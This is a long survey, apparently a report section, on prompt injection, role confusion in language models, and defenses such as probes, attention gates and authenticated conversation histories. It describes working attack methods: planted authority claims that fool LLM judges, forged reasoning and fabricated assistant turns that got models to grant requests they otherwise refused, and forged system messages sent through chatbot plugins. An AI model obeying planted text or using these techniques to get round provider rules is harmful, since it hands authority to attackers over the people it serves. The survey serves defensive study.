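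Each attack had several versions, all aimed at the same harmful result. Some versions told the agent what to do, while others misstated the rules, the available options, the consequences of a choice, the meaning of a figure, or the current facts. With no added defense, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

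A defense that detects and removes suspicious text lowered the success rate of direct orders from 15.0% to 2.4%, but lowered that of false statements about the current facts only from 18.6% to 12.1%. Another defense limited which tools the agent could use and with what settings, but it barely helped because the agent needed the refund tool to do its job. Only one defense brought the average attack success rate close to zero, at 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks when there was no attack.

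Zhang, Bertran and colleagues count planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whatever its wording. The buyer may say why he wants a refund, but he can't set the amount. That boundary was clear to the agent because the user had named the record that settled the question. Without such a statement, an agent may correctly treat tool output as information and still be unable to tell which information should decide the matter.

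### Untrusted text in a tool result

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to grade another model's answers or filter harmful messages. The text under review may come from someone who wants a favorable verdict, and developers often paste it into the user message with the question. Tool output has the lowest rank, so putting the text in a tool result instead should in principle make the judge harder to manipulate.

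Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested this idea on seven models acting as judges. They presented the text for review as if it were the result of a tool call the judge had made. The judges had to mark answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, score replies from 1 to 10, and choose the better of two replies.

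Another model searched for text that would win a favorable verdict, revising it over seven rounds. The researchers repeated the search 18 times for each combination of model, task and layout, then tested the best text from each search on questions not used in that search. Each text had to work unchanged on every question, which is harder than tailoring a text to each one.

Moving the text into a tool result made the judge harder to fool in only one of 60 comparisons and easier to fool in 29. The other 30 showed no clear difference. The harm was greatest on the mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers to those problems that the judge accepted. In all four layouts, the judge's instructions were in the system message.

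| Judge | User message | Tool result | User message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

Success varied widely between searches, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 2% and 63% for GPT-5.4 is far too large to be chance. A warning that the text was untrusted almost eliminated the attacks when the text was in the user message, but did nothing when the text was in a tool result.

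The successful texts typically repeated the verdict the attacker wanted and added an authority claim. Some said that a check had already confirmed the answer, and others claimed the right to dictate the result. Gros and Gleave suggest that models may accept a claim of earlier verification more readily in a tool result because tools were usually reliable during the models' training.

The experiment is a limited guide to current systems because most of the models ran with their default settings and did not report any extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate of attacks placed in tool results fell from 97% to 27%. They did not search for new attacks against that setting, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, attacks placed in tool results succeeded only 1% of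 the time against GPT-4o-mini, but those attacks were simple and unoptimized.

### Two meanings of a role

Gros and Gleave attribute the problem to a role indicating both where text came from and how far to trust it. The two often don't match. If a user says that a shop closes at six and the shop's website lists five, the website is probably right, but the user still decides what the assistant should do. A ranking of instructions that puts the user above the tool is therefore the wrong ranking for evidence about opening hours.

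The tool role also covers sources of very different quality. At Hill Court, it holds the results of both the staff check and the mailbox search. A model that learned to distrust all tool output would ignore the staff check, while one that learned to trust tool output from reliable tools might also believe whatever the mailbox search returns.

The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the way models represent roles internally may also contribute to the failures. But the explanation fits the results better than the idea that models only need to learn the ranking more thoroughly. A planted statement that an earlier check confirmed an answer is false evidence, and a rule about whose orders to follow does not determine whether a model should believe it.

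Gros and Gleave propose separating tool results that the model should only read from those that may contain instructions for it to follow, such as a list of tasks the user has asked it to complete. They also suggest that providers add a dedicated way to mark untrusted text within a message.

### More levels than roles

Software could also use the message role only to show where a message came from, and mark its authority separately. This would help in a group chat, where administrators and ordinary members all write as users, or in a coding project with several layers of instruction files. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such marks.

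The researchers labeled individual instructions within a message with numbers and told the model to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflicted. Their 853 tasks had up to 12 priority levels. In about half, the model had to write a short program under contradictory style rules. In the rest, it followed instructions adapted from 46 real-world agents. No attacker wrote the conflicting instructions, and none were disguised.

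Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models tested, at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.2%. These are large, recent models, unlike the small ones in the comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks. GPT-5.4 scored far higher, 98.3%, on conflicts between system and user messages in McCauley and colleagues' test.

The scoring explains part of the contrast. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction. The programming tasks have six on average, and the code must also work. If a model followed each of six instructions 87% of the time, independently, it would satisfy all six only 43% of the time. To test how much the levels matter, the researchers kept the number of winning instructions fixed and increased the levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points depending on the model,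 with the largest drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high reasoning setting. The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. In a version where the larger number wins, the researchers changed each number by at most three without changing the order. This changed GPT-5.4's pass-or-fail result on 16.4% of the programming tasks and Opus 4.6's on 8.0%. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of these changes, but a program that compared the numbers would give the same order every time.

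Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that trusted software assigns the numbers, based on facts such as an account's position in an organization. They acknowledge that an attacker could label his own instructions with a high level of authority, but they did not test this. The labels are ordinary text, so software that uses them has to remove any that a sender types.

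## Why text that sounds like a role is treated as that role

A model that obeys a command in a web page may have registered the text as the user's, or it may have registered it as tool output and obeyed anyway. Tests of behavior can't distinguish these two failures because the reply looks the same. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026), Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal numbers instead. They concluded that models infer who is speaking mostly from how text sounds, and only weakly from the markers that the chat template puts around it. They use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model internally treats text as belonging to a role other than the one on its label.

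A model that identifies a web page as tool output can ignore any command in it, however the attacker words it, but a model that has only learned to recognize common attacks can refuse only those that resemble its training examples.

### How a role probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which each layer updates. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from these states. A role probe estimates which role the model has assigned to a token.

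Real conversations are poor training material for such a probe. User messages have user markers around them, but they also tend to be questions and requests, so a probe could learn to recognize questions and never use the markers. Ye and colleagues therefore built a training set in which only the markers vary:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, none of it written as a conversation.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside the markers of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. The reasoning role holds what many models write for themselves before they reply.
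3. They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded the state of every token in the passages, leaving out the markers.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from a token's state alone, which markers surrounded it.

Suppose one passage is "The water will be off on Thursday." The word "Thursday" has five states, one for each copy. The wording is identical in all five, so the differences come from the markers. In many models the assistant's reply also comes later in the sequence, after the reasoning, so the researchers added random filler to the other copies to align the positions.

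For a state *h*, the classifier gives each role *r* a probability:

> P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

Here *w*ᵣ is a list of weights and *b*ᵣ a constant, both learned when the probe is trained, and the sum runs over all the roles. The formula uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, so a linear probe can find a role only if that role corresponds to a direction in the space of states. The probabilities add up to 100%, so the probe has to assign some role even to text without markers. Averaging each role's probability over a stretch of text gives that text a user score, a reasoning score, and so on.

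Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web passages held out of its training data and also identified the roles in real conversations, though its training data included no real conversations.

### Writing style against the markers

The first test of the probes used a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The probes scored the conversation with the correct markers, with no markers, and with all of it inside user markers. The table gives the average score, in percent, that each kind of text received for its original role.

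| Markers | Reasoning | User's messages | Assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 74 | 96 |
| None | 83 | 75 | 92 |
| User markers around everything | 85 | 82 | 92 |

The second row is not alarming by itself, because without markers the writing is the only evidence of who is speaking, and a human reader would guess the same way. But in the third row, the markers clearly identified the speaker and still had almost no effect on the scores. The model's reasoning got a user score of only 2%, although it was all inside user markers.

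One conversation is weak evidence, so a repeat of the test used 200 real conversations on four open models. This version put everything inside tool markers, where a user-style command hidden in a web page would appear.

| Model | User score inside user markers | User score inside tool markers | Tool score inside tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
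| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool markers lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points, so they affected the states somewhat, but the users' writing style affected them much more. If the markers alone decided the role, the user score inside tool markers would be close to zero.

The same weakness let outside text pass for a model's own reasoning. Forged reasoning led six OpenAI models to grant requests they otherwise refused. Rewording the forged text to remove the reasoning style while keeping the argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

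### Declarations and position

Users have no single style to imitate, so Ye and colleagues varied the user score by writing 212 frames for one fixed command. Some named the speaker, some copied the message formats of other models, and 30 gave no sign of a role. The frames that named the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by user score. A typed claim that the text came from the user therefore pushed the command toward the states that real user markers produce, without any check on whether the claim was true.

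The researchers then ran 1,000 trials with an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The user asked it to summarize a web page that contained the command to send a file of secrets to an outside address. The researchers ranked the trials by the command's user score, which they calculated from the input alone. The agent complied 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. The score also predicted compliance among frames that declared the same role. In their regression, a ten-percentage-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.8.

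Declaring a role in plain text may work because the practice is older than role markers. Around 2020, people got useful answers from a model by writing the prompt as a dialogue, with the speaker's name before each line. Developers later replaced the names with control tokens. Charles Ye, the paper's first author, suspects that models learn much of their role behavior in their earliest training, on general text, and that later training has trouble overriding it.

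Position was the strongest cue for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the very start of a sequence had a system score near 100%, and the score fell almost steadily from there. A genuine, correctly marked system message inserted at the hundredth token scored only 5%. This may partly explain why developers' instructions lose force in long contexts. On 160 conflicts between a system message and a user message, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction would win with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length alone. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ye and colleagues tested position only on this model, and developers train models on system messages in quite different ways.

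Role confusion can happen without an attacker. In their write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues point to reported cases in which Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command and, in a later turn, followed it as if the user had sent it. They don't say how often this happens. An agent that needs the user's permission before it acts could mistake its own text for that permission.

### Whether the confusion causes the compliance

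A score can predict compliance without measuring anything the model acts on. Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, rebuilt the experiments with gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful prompts on one consumer graphics card, and his results went in the same direction as the originals. He then asked whether the probe was like a thermometer, which can detect an illness but can't cure it.

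To find out, he shifted the model's states along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. Compliance barely changed, but it also barely changed when he shifted the states along a direction he had built to separate compliance from refusal, so his method might not have been able to detect an effect. He then replaced the states of the forged reasoning with those of its reworded version. Compliance fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect.

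Mogford says the question is still open, but two of his observations are evidence against the causal explanation. About 95% of the difference between the forged reasoning and its reworded version lay outside the directions the probes measured, and the score no longer predicted success among texts in the same style.

In reply, Ye agreed that the probes measure something downstream of whatever the model uses, and said his own attempts to steer models this way had not been robust. His causal argument rests on the 1,000 agent trials. The command was the same in every trial, and the researchers measured the score before the agent replied, so the reply can't have caused the score. Some third factor could have caused both the score and the reply, but it would have to respond to real markers and false declarations, and increase compliance. Ye argues that any such factor would be the role itself or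 a part of it.

That argument is plausible but incomplete. A frame that copies a chat format might raise the user score and, independently, increase compliance by making the command stand out from the page around it. The score and compliance would then rise together without either causing the other. Comparing frames that declare the same role partly addresses this problem, but those frames still differ in format. Ye accepts that other explanations are harder to rule out for the forged reasoning, because rewording it changes many things at once.

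Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, intervened more successfully, though on a different distinction. They put the same short command in a user message either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. A probe could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.92 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the link between quotation marks and role was the reverse of the one in its training data. They then took pairs of requests that needed different tools and, from one run to the other, copied only the part of the model's internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data. In Qwen's layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of the choices, while copying everything except that part changed only 4% to 7%.

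So a direction of this kind can affect the model's behavior, at least in the later layers of a small model. But the copied part may also have carried information about which tool to use, since the two requests differed in that as well. Both kinds of command were in the user role, so the experiment concerns what the user wants done with a text, not which role the text came in.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested the link on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, comparing 2,000 planted instructions per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. A role probe adapted to measure the system score distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with AUROCs of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma. It distinguished failed attacks less well, at 0.63 and 0.76, as one would expect if role confusion contributes to success. But a measure of how far the model's attention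 had moved away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89, so role scores probably don't capture everything that makes these attacks work.

### Cues that differ between models

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion weights each. A linear probe can find a role only if the model represents it as a direction. Every model they tested separated user from assistant text linearly, but fewer separated reasoning. Most of the detailed results come from gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually good at separating all the roles.

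Outside researchers can't examine the internals of closed models, but they can ask the models questions. Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. Some conversations had misleading content, such as a user's words inside a tool result. Others had misleading structure, with ordinary text that resembled a message boundary placed around random web text that gave no hint of its sender. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content but failed on false structure. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about content. Closed models therefore rely on different mixtures of cues, so the claim that models judge roles by style is too simple for them.

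A simple, reliable way to identify the role of a piece of text is to find the most recent control token and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues show that a network with two layers could do this. Large models don't reliably learn this rule because ordinary training doesn't require it. In normal conversations, the style, layout and control tokens all indicate the same role, so a model that uses any of them gets the right answer.

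Training against one false cue can make a model depend on another. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on clean conversations, and it learned to judge by content. Further training taught it to resist misleading content, but it began to accept false message boundaries, which it had previously resisted. In Qwen3.5-27B, resistance to one cue transferred poorly to the other. Training it on false boundaries did not improve its accuracy on misleading content. Training it on misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of false boundary, to 36.2% at most, and did not protect it against imitations of Qwen's own format.

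In a set of simple tests, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time when the planted text combined a user's phrasing with a false boundary. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. On harder office tasks, Claude Opus 5 did what the planted text asked 29.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% when the real user asked for the same things, so the planted text had about as much authority as the user. The tests let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, but some real tools would filter them.

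Ye and colleagues report that newer closed models mostly resist forged reasoning, but they believe these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning and still do not perceive roles correctly. Ye considers this a bad tradeoff, since a model's written reasoning is less useful to people who monitor it if the model doesn't reliably act on it. He calls this a suspicion, and the write-up offers no measurements for it.

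Trained probes can find a trace of the markers in the model's states, but the trace is too weak to override other cues. This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than that of the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who took the paper as confirmation that models can't distinguish privileged text from untrusted input. Several groups have tried to strengthen the trace.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

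One approach trains the model on clearly divided inputs without changing its design. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes how the designer reserves certain delimiter tokens and trains the model to follow instructions only from the part of the input that those tokens mark as the prompt. SecAlign, a later method, uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer answering the user over following an instruction planted in the data.

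Another approach changes the numbers that enter the model. Normally a token starts with the same list of numbers, its embedding, wherever it appears, so a command in a web page and the same command from the user look identical except for their surroundings. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens. If *E*(*t*) is the usual embedding of token *t* and *R* is a fixed rotation, then:

> input for *t* as an instruction = *E*(*t*)
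>
> input for *t* as data = *R* · *E*(*t*)

Each word in a tool result is then represented differently from the same word in a user message, starting at the first layer. The software chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't change that choice by rewording the text.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes at a later point, in the attention heads. Each layer of a model has dozens of these heads, which control how much a token's state takes from every earlier token. The method adds a small set of gates to each head, and each gate multiplies the head's weight on trusted or untrusted text by a learned number between 0 and 1. The gates can block a tool result from heads that help the model follow instructions, while other heads still use it for information. For gpt-oss-20b, the gates add 18,432 trainable parameters, compared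 with 38 million for SecAlign.

Shilov and colleagues trained the gates and SecAlign on the same examples and attacked both with a second model that learned from its successes. The table gives the highest success rate any version of this attacker reached, and each model's score on difficult exam questions, with five worked examples before each question.

| Model | Defense | Highest attack success | Exam score |
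|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 97% | 68.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | SecAlign | 85% | 59.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Attention gates | 10% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 99% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign | 82% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Attention gates | 1% | 54.8% |

SecAlign's exam score fell sharply on Llama because the model often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. The training examples had all been single exchanges, and Shilov and colleagues think more varied ones might fix this. With ASIDE, gpt-oss-20b did as well as the original model on questions without worked examples but scored 52.1% with them. It also largely lost the ability to call tools and completed at most 10% of the tasks on a standard agent test. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to this model themselves, so ASIDE's designers might get better results.

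The gates also improved the role scores. Shilov and colleagues trained role probes using Ye and colleagues' method and applied them to gpt-oss-20b on the agent test. With the gates, tool output got a much higher tool score than in the original model, and planted instructions got a lower user score. Better role perception again accompanied better resistance, but this result doesn't show which caused the other.

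The gates are only a partial defense. Attackers who could read the model's internal numbers still reached a 50% success rate, using about three times as much computation. On one agent test with no attacks, Llama completed 18.3% of its tasks with the gates and 33.7% without them. The gates can also make a model less likely to report an attack. When researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to summarize emails and flag planted instructions, it flagged 11% of the instructions without the gates and 3% with them, presumably because most heads attended less to the text containing the instructions.

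Probes can also detect role confusion without changing the model. The serving software has the true role of every text, so it can raise an alarm whenever a probe classifies part of a tool result as the user's words. Probes built in much the same way as Ye and colleagues' were poor at this. Edelman and colleagues instead trained probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, and these separated clean inputs from successful attacks almost perfectly. The method detects only text that the model mistakes for another role's. It would miss the buyer's inflated refund figure in Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' test, because the agent could correctly treat the figure as a tool result and still get the refund wrong.

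*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* also recommends designing models to separate trusted from untrusted text. It compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, a type of software flaw that engineers contained only after decades of layered defenses and a move to safer programming languages.

Even a perfect separation would depend on someone else's decision about what to trust. Shilov and colleagues' gates treat the user's messages as trusted and tool output as untrusted because the software labels them that way. Some tasks need exceptions, such as following a web page's instructions to install a program.

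## Conversation histories written by the client

The gates that Shilov and colleagues added to a model work only if software labels every message correctly. In many applications that software includes the client, the program that sends requests to the model's interface. The client labels both the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, so it can include a reply the model never wrote or a result from a tool that nobody ran. The template then puts genuine control tokens around the false message, so a filter that checks typed text for control tokens does not detect it.

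### A request and its history

Many interfaces to language models are stateless, which means that they keep nothing from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, the client has to send the full conversation every time. OpenAI also describes each request for text as independent and stateless, although it offers ways to store a conversation on its servers. One of the examples in Anthropic's guide is a request with these parts:

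| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | claude-opus-5-5 |
| Longest reply allowed | 1,024 tokens |
| Message 1, user | Hello, Claude |
| Message 2, assistant | Hello! |
| Message 3, user | Can you describe LLMs to me? |

In the guide, the model wrote "Hello!" in reply to an earlier request that held only the first message, and the client then copied that exchange into this request. A client that skipped the first request and made up the greeting would send exactly the same text. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns need not come from Claude and that they can use "synthetic assistant messages".

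*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on the integrity of conversation histories, gives a notation for this arrangement. Let H(t) be the stored history before turn *t*, P(t) the current prompt, A the software that assembles them into a context, and M the model. The reply is:

> r(t) = M(A(H(t), P(t)))

In a genuine conversation, the history also grows by one exchange at a time:

> H(t + 1) = H(t), followed by P(t) and r(t)

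Only the first equation involves the model, which computes a reply from whatever history it receives. Whether the second equation holds depends on the program that keeps the history.

The client also reports the results of tool calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the same interface, the model calls a tool to get the current level of a stock index. The client is supposed to look it up and send back the result, "259.75 USD". Anthropic's server does not run this kind of tool, so the client could send any figure without looking it up.

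The staff check at Hill Court has the same weakness. If the resident's own client supplies the conversation history, that history can include a false result identifying him as the building manager, even though the check never ran.

### Who can write a false turn

The risk depends on which program keeps the history.

| Where the history is kept | Who can write a false turn | Whose trust it breaks |
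|---|---|---|
| The developer's server | The developer, or an intruder on the server | The end user's, or the developer's if there is an intruder |
| The end user's browser | The end user | The developer's |
| The end user's own program, which calls the interface directly | The end user | The provider's |

When the developer's server keeps the history, the end user can only add a new message. Developers don't need to invent turns to get around their own rules, since they can change those rules, but they could invent turns that misreport to the model what the user asked for or agreed to. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* also considers attackers who can change the stored history, for instance through a compromised database or a shared memory that several agents can write to.

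Some developers store the conversation history in the user's browser, which sends all of it to the server with each new message. The user can change what the browser sends. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined chatbot plugins, ready-made components that website owners add to their pages. Eight of the plugins, in use on about 8,000 websites, had the browser send the full history and did not check whether it was authentic. Seven of the eight accepted invented messages in both the assistant and the system role.

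The website owner might never notice a forged message. The plugins' administration pages recorded the chatbot's original opening message even when the visitor's request had replaced it, and they left out all system messages, original or forged.

The request as a whole is still labeled correctly, because it comes from the website owner's account and passes the provider's check of that account. But a visitor wrote its system message, and the model gives the visitor the authority that the owner meant to keep.

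On Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, Anthropic lets the client place system messages later in a conversation, with the same authority as the instructions at the start. This gives developers a new reason to check the roles in a message list that comes from a browser, because a server that forwards the list unchanged could give a visitor's text that authority.

An end user who calls the interface directly is also the developer, so the only rules a false turn could undermine are the provider's. A user who wants the model to relax one of those rules may do better to show it a fabricated conversation in which it has already done so than to try to persuade it.

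### Why a model gives weight to its own apparent words

A person who receives a forged letter with her signature on it may remember that she never wrote it. A model has only the transcript, so it can't check the replies attributed to it against a memory of what it wrote.

The way models work also favors consistency with the transcript. In most text, a speaker who agrees to do something then does it, so a model tends to predict that continuation. Earlier replies also serve as examples of how the assistant behaves in this conversation. This is useful in ordinary conversations, since an assistant that ignored its previous answers would contradict itself.

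A model might still notice that a reply doesn't sound like its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models with assistant training recognize their own output and react to it. In one experiment, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer a question, look for signs such as an abrupt change of style, and then say whether they had. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models a similar question about their earlier replies, which may be genuine, entirely inserted, or genuine except for an inserted beginning.

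A model's ability to recognize its own writing could expose a crude forgery, but it could not authenticate a conversation history. A client can take a real reply from one conversation and put it in another. The model would be right to recognize the words as its own, although it never said them to this user about this request.

### Measurements from 2024 and after

In 2024, Wei and colleagues studied the hardest case for an attacker, in which the attacker can only send messages, like a visitor to a web chat. They wrote an invented earlier exchange inside a message. To test whether a model treated this exchange as part of the conversation, they asked it to repeat its last reply and checked whether it returned the invented one.

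They then tested invented exchanges in which the assistant had already agreed to a request or answered others like it. In up to 98% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 97% on Llama-2 and 86% on Llama-3, the model gave a response that its developer had meant to prevent. All three models are several generations old, so the figures don't describe current products.

The technique relied on role confusion because the invented exchange sat inside a user message. A client that writes the history doesn't have to make user text look like an assistant's reply, since the interface accepts messages labeled as the assistant's.

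Newer studies examine this easier case. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* reports that injection was three to eight times as successful when attackers could forge a history in the chatbot plugins. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) considers an attacker who rewrites a deployed system's stored history. In every model it evaluated, planted text did the most damage when it was written as an instruction. The paper recommends authenticating stored conversations before putting them back into a model's context.

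### Legitimate uses of turns the model did not write

A provider could refuse every assistant turn that its model had not produced, but it would break a good deal of ordinary software.

Developers use invented turns to give a model worked examples. *Mockingbird* (Jia, Obinata and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a language model stands in for a function in a computer program. Each past call appears in the history as a user message with the inputs and an assistant message with the result. If the model gets an answer wrong during a training phase, the framework prompts it to explain the mistake, then replaces the wrong result in the history with the right one and the model's reasoning with notes on how to avoid the error. On the next call, the model reads a false record in which it answered correctly. This is deliberate, because a record of wrong answers would be a bad example.

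A developer can also write the beginning of the model's next reply, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant. The client supplies the answer up to the bracket before the letter and limits the reply to one token. The model then adds only the letter, which a program can read without interpreting a sentence.

End users have reasons to edit a history too. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, built a chat program that lets a user ask for an edit to the whole conversation, such as changing the year in a question about a country's output from 2021 to 2022. A model then rewrites the user's earlier messages and the assistant's replies to match. In a study of 17 people, mostly technology professionals, participants found the edited conversations clearer and were less inclined to start again. Editing cut the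 average length of the sample conversations from 581 tokens to 238. About 71% of the tokens in the unedited versions concerned things the user had since changed or dropped.

Barry and Hines acknowledge that editable transcripts could make it easier to disguise earlier context and harder to establish why a model behaved as it did. Existing products such as ChatGPT and Claude are more restrictive. They let a user edit an earlier message, but the edit starts a new branch and leaves the original conversation unchanged.

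Conversations also move between systems. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that chooses among several companies' models for each request and translates between their formats. A conversation that passes through such a router can contain replies from different models, and each model receives the others' replies under the assistant label. The label therefore doesn't show that the model reading the history wrote those replies, even when no one has forged anything.

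### Histories that the provider stores

A provider can keep the conversation on its own servers and give the client an identifier. The client then sends only the identifier and the new message. OpenAI's interface lets a client refer to the previous response by its identifier or create a conversation object. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but items in a conversation object have no such limit. Anthropic is testing a similar feature called message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request.

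If a client refers to a stored response, the provider knows that its model produced that response and that the client has not altered it since. The model still reads the same kind of context as when the client sends the history, and OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input.

The guarantee does not cover everything in the store. A developer who creates a conversation object supplies its first items, and OpenAI's list of item types includes tool calls and tool outputs. In *New*, a thread about the feature on OpenAI's developer forum, one user pointed out that a client can delete items and add new ones without running a model on them. So the presence of an item in a stored conversation does not show that the provider's model or any tool produced it.

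The provider also doesn't have to store the conversation. In a code example from OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the client turns storage off, keeps its own list, and adds each response to the list before sending the next request. Anthropic likewise describes its interface as stateless by default. A user who calls the interface directly can invent turns by including them in the full list they send.

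The feature is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't trust browsers. If the developer's server keeps the identifier and accepts only a new message from the visitor, the visitor cannot submit a history. A developer who lets the browser hold the identifier must check that it belongs to the logged-in visitor, or one visitor might continue another's conversation.

A developer can get much the same protection while leaving the history in the browser. The server computes a tag over the history with a secret key, as in Johansson's scheme, sends both to the browser, and checks the tag when they come back. The visitor can't compute a valid tag for an altered history. He could still return an older history with its old tag, such as one from before the assistant refused something, so the server also has to record which version is the latest.

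### Signed and encrypted reasoning

Providers have begun to protect the model's reasoning in the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, each block of Claude's reasoning has a signature showing that Claude generated it, which Anthropic's server checks when the client sends the block back. The signature authenticates only the block, so a client could still place a genuine block among different messages.

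Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter check that also covers the conversation before the block. The server rejects the request if the client has changed the system prompt, the set of tools or any earlier message since the model wrote the reasoning. The client can opt to have the server remove the affected reasoning instead. Adding messages at the end doesn't trigger the check. Developers who used to update the system prompt mid-conversation, for instance to give the current time, now have to add a new system message.

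According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

Anthropic designed the check to prevent misuse of Claude's reasoning, not to catch false claims of permission. In a help-center article also titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says it encrypts the reasoning to stop others from using it to train rival models without permission. Without the check, a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The developer documentation gives a broader purpose, which is to stop someone from taking reasoning written under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile,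 set.

The check has two large gaps as a test of whether a history is genuine. A client can remove all the reasoning blocks, which Anthropic suggests as a way to recover from an error, and this leaves no signature to check the visible messages against. A client can also invent turns at the start of a conversation, before the model has written any reasoning. The first genuine block will be bound to those turns, and later checks will confirm only that nobody has changed them since.

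On some models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use the block. This ties the reasoning to an Anthropic customer, which may be a company with thousands of end users.

OpenAI's API returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form, and OpenAI's guide tells clients that keep their own conversation history to send every item back. The guide does not mention a comparable check on the surrounding messages.

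### Refusal of an unfinished reply

Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its newer models, which return an error when a request ends with a partial assistant reply. The example about the Latin word for ant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement on November 30, 2026. Agno, a software company, places the change at Claude 4.6 in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

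The refusal guarantees that the model begins its current reply itself. It has no effect on earlier replies, because an invented assistant turn followed by a user message has the same form as an ordinary history. Agno fixed the error by adding a user message whenever a conversation ended with an assistant turn. The assistant turn stays in the context, and the model treats it as one of its own earlier replies.

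Anthropic allows one exception, which works much more like authentication. If a model stops partway through a reply for policy reasons, the client may be able to have another model complete the unfinished text. The client needs a token that the server issued with the refusal, and has to use it within five minutes from the same organization. By default, the server rejects the request if the text differs from what the first model wrote. The provider can confirm that the unfinished reply is genuine by comparing it with its own record.

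### Ranking history below the user

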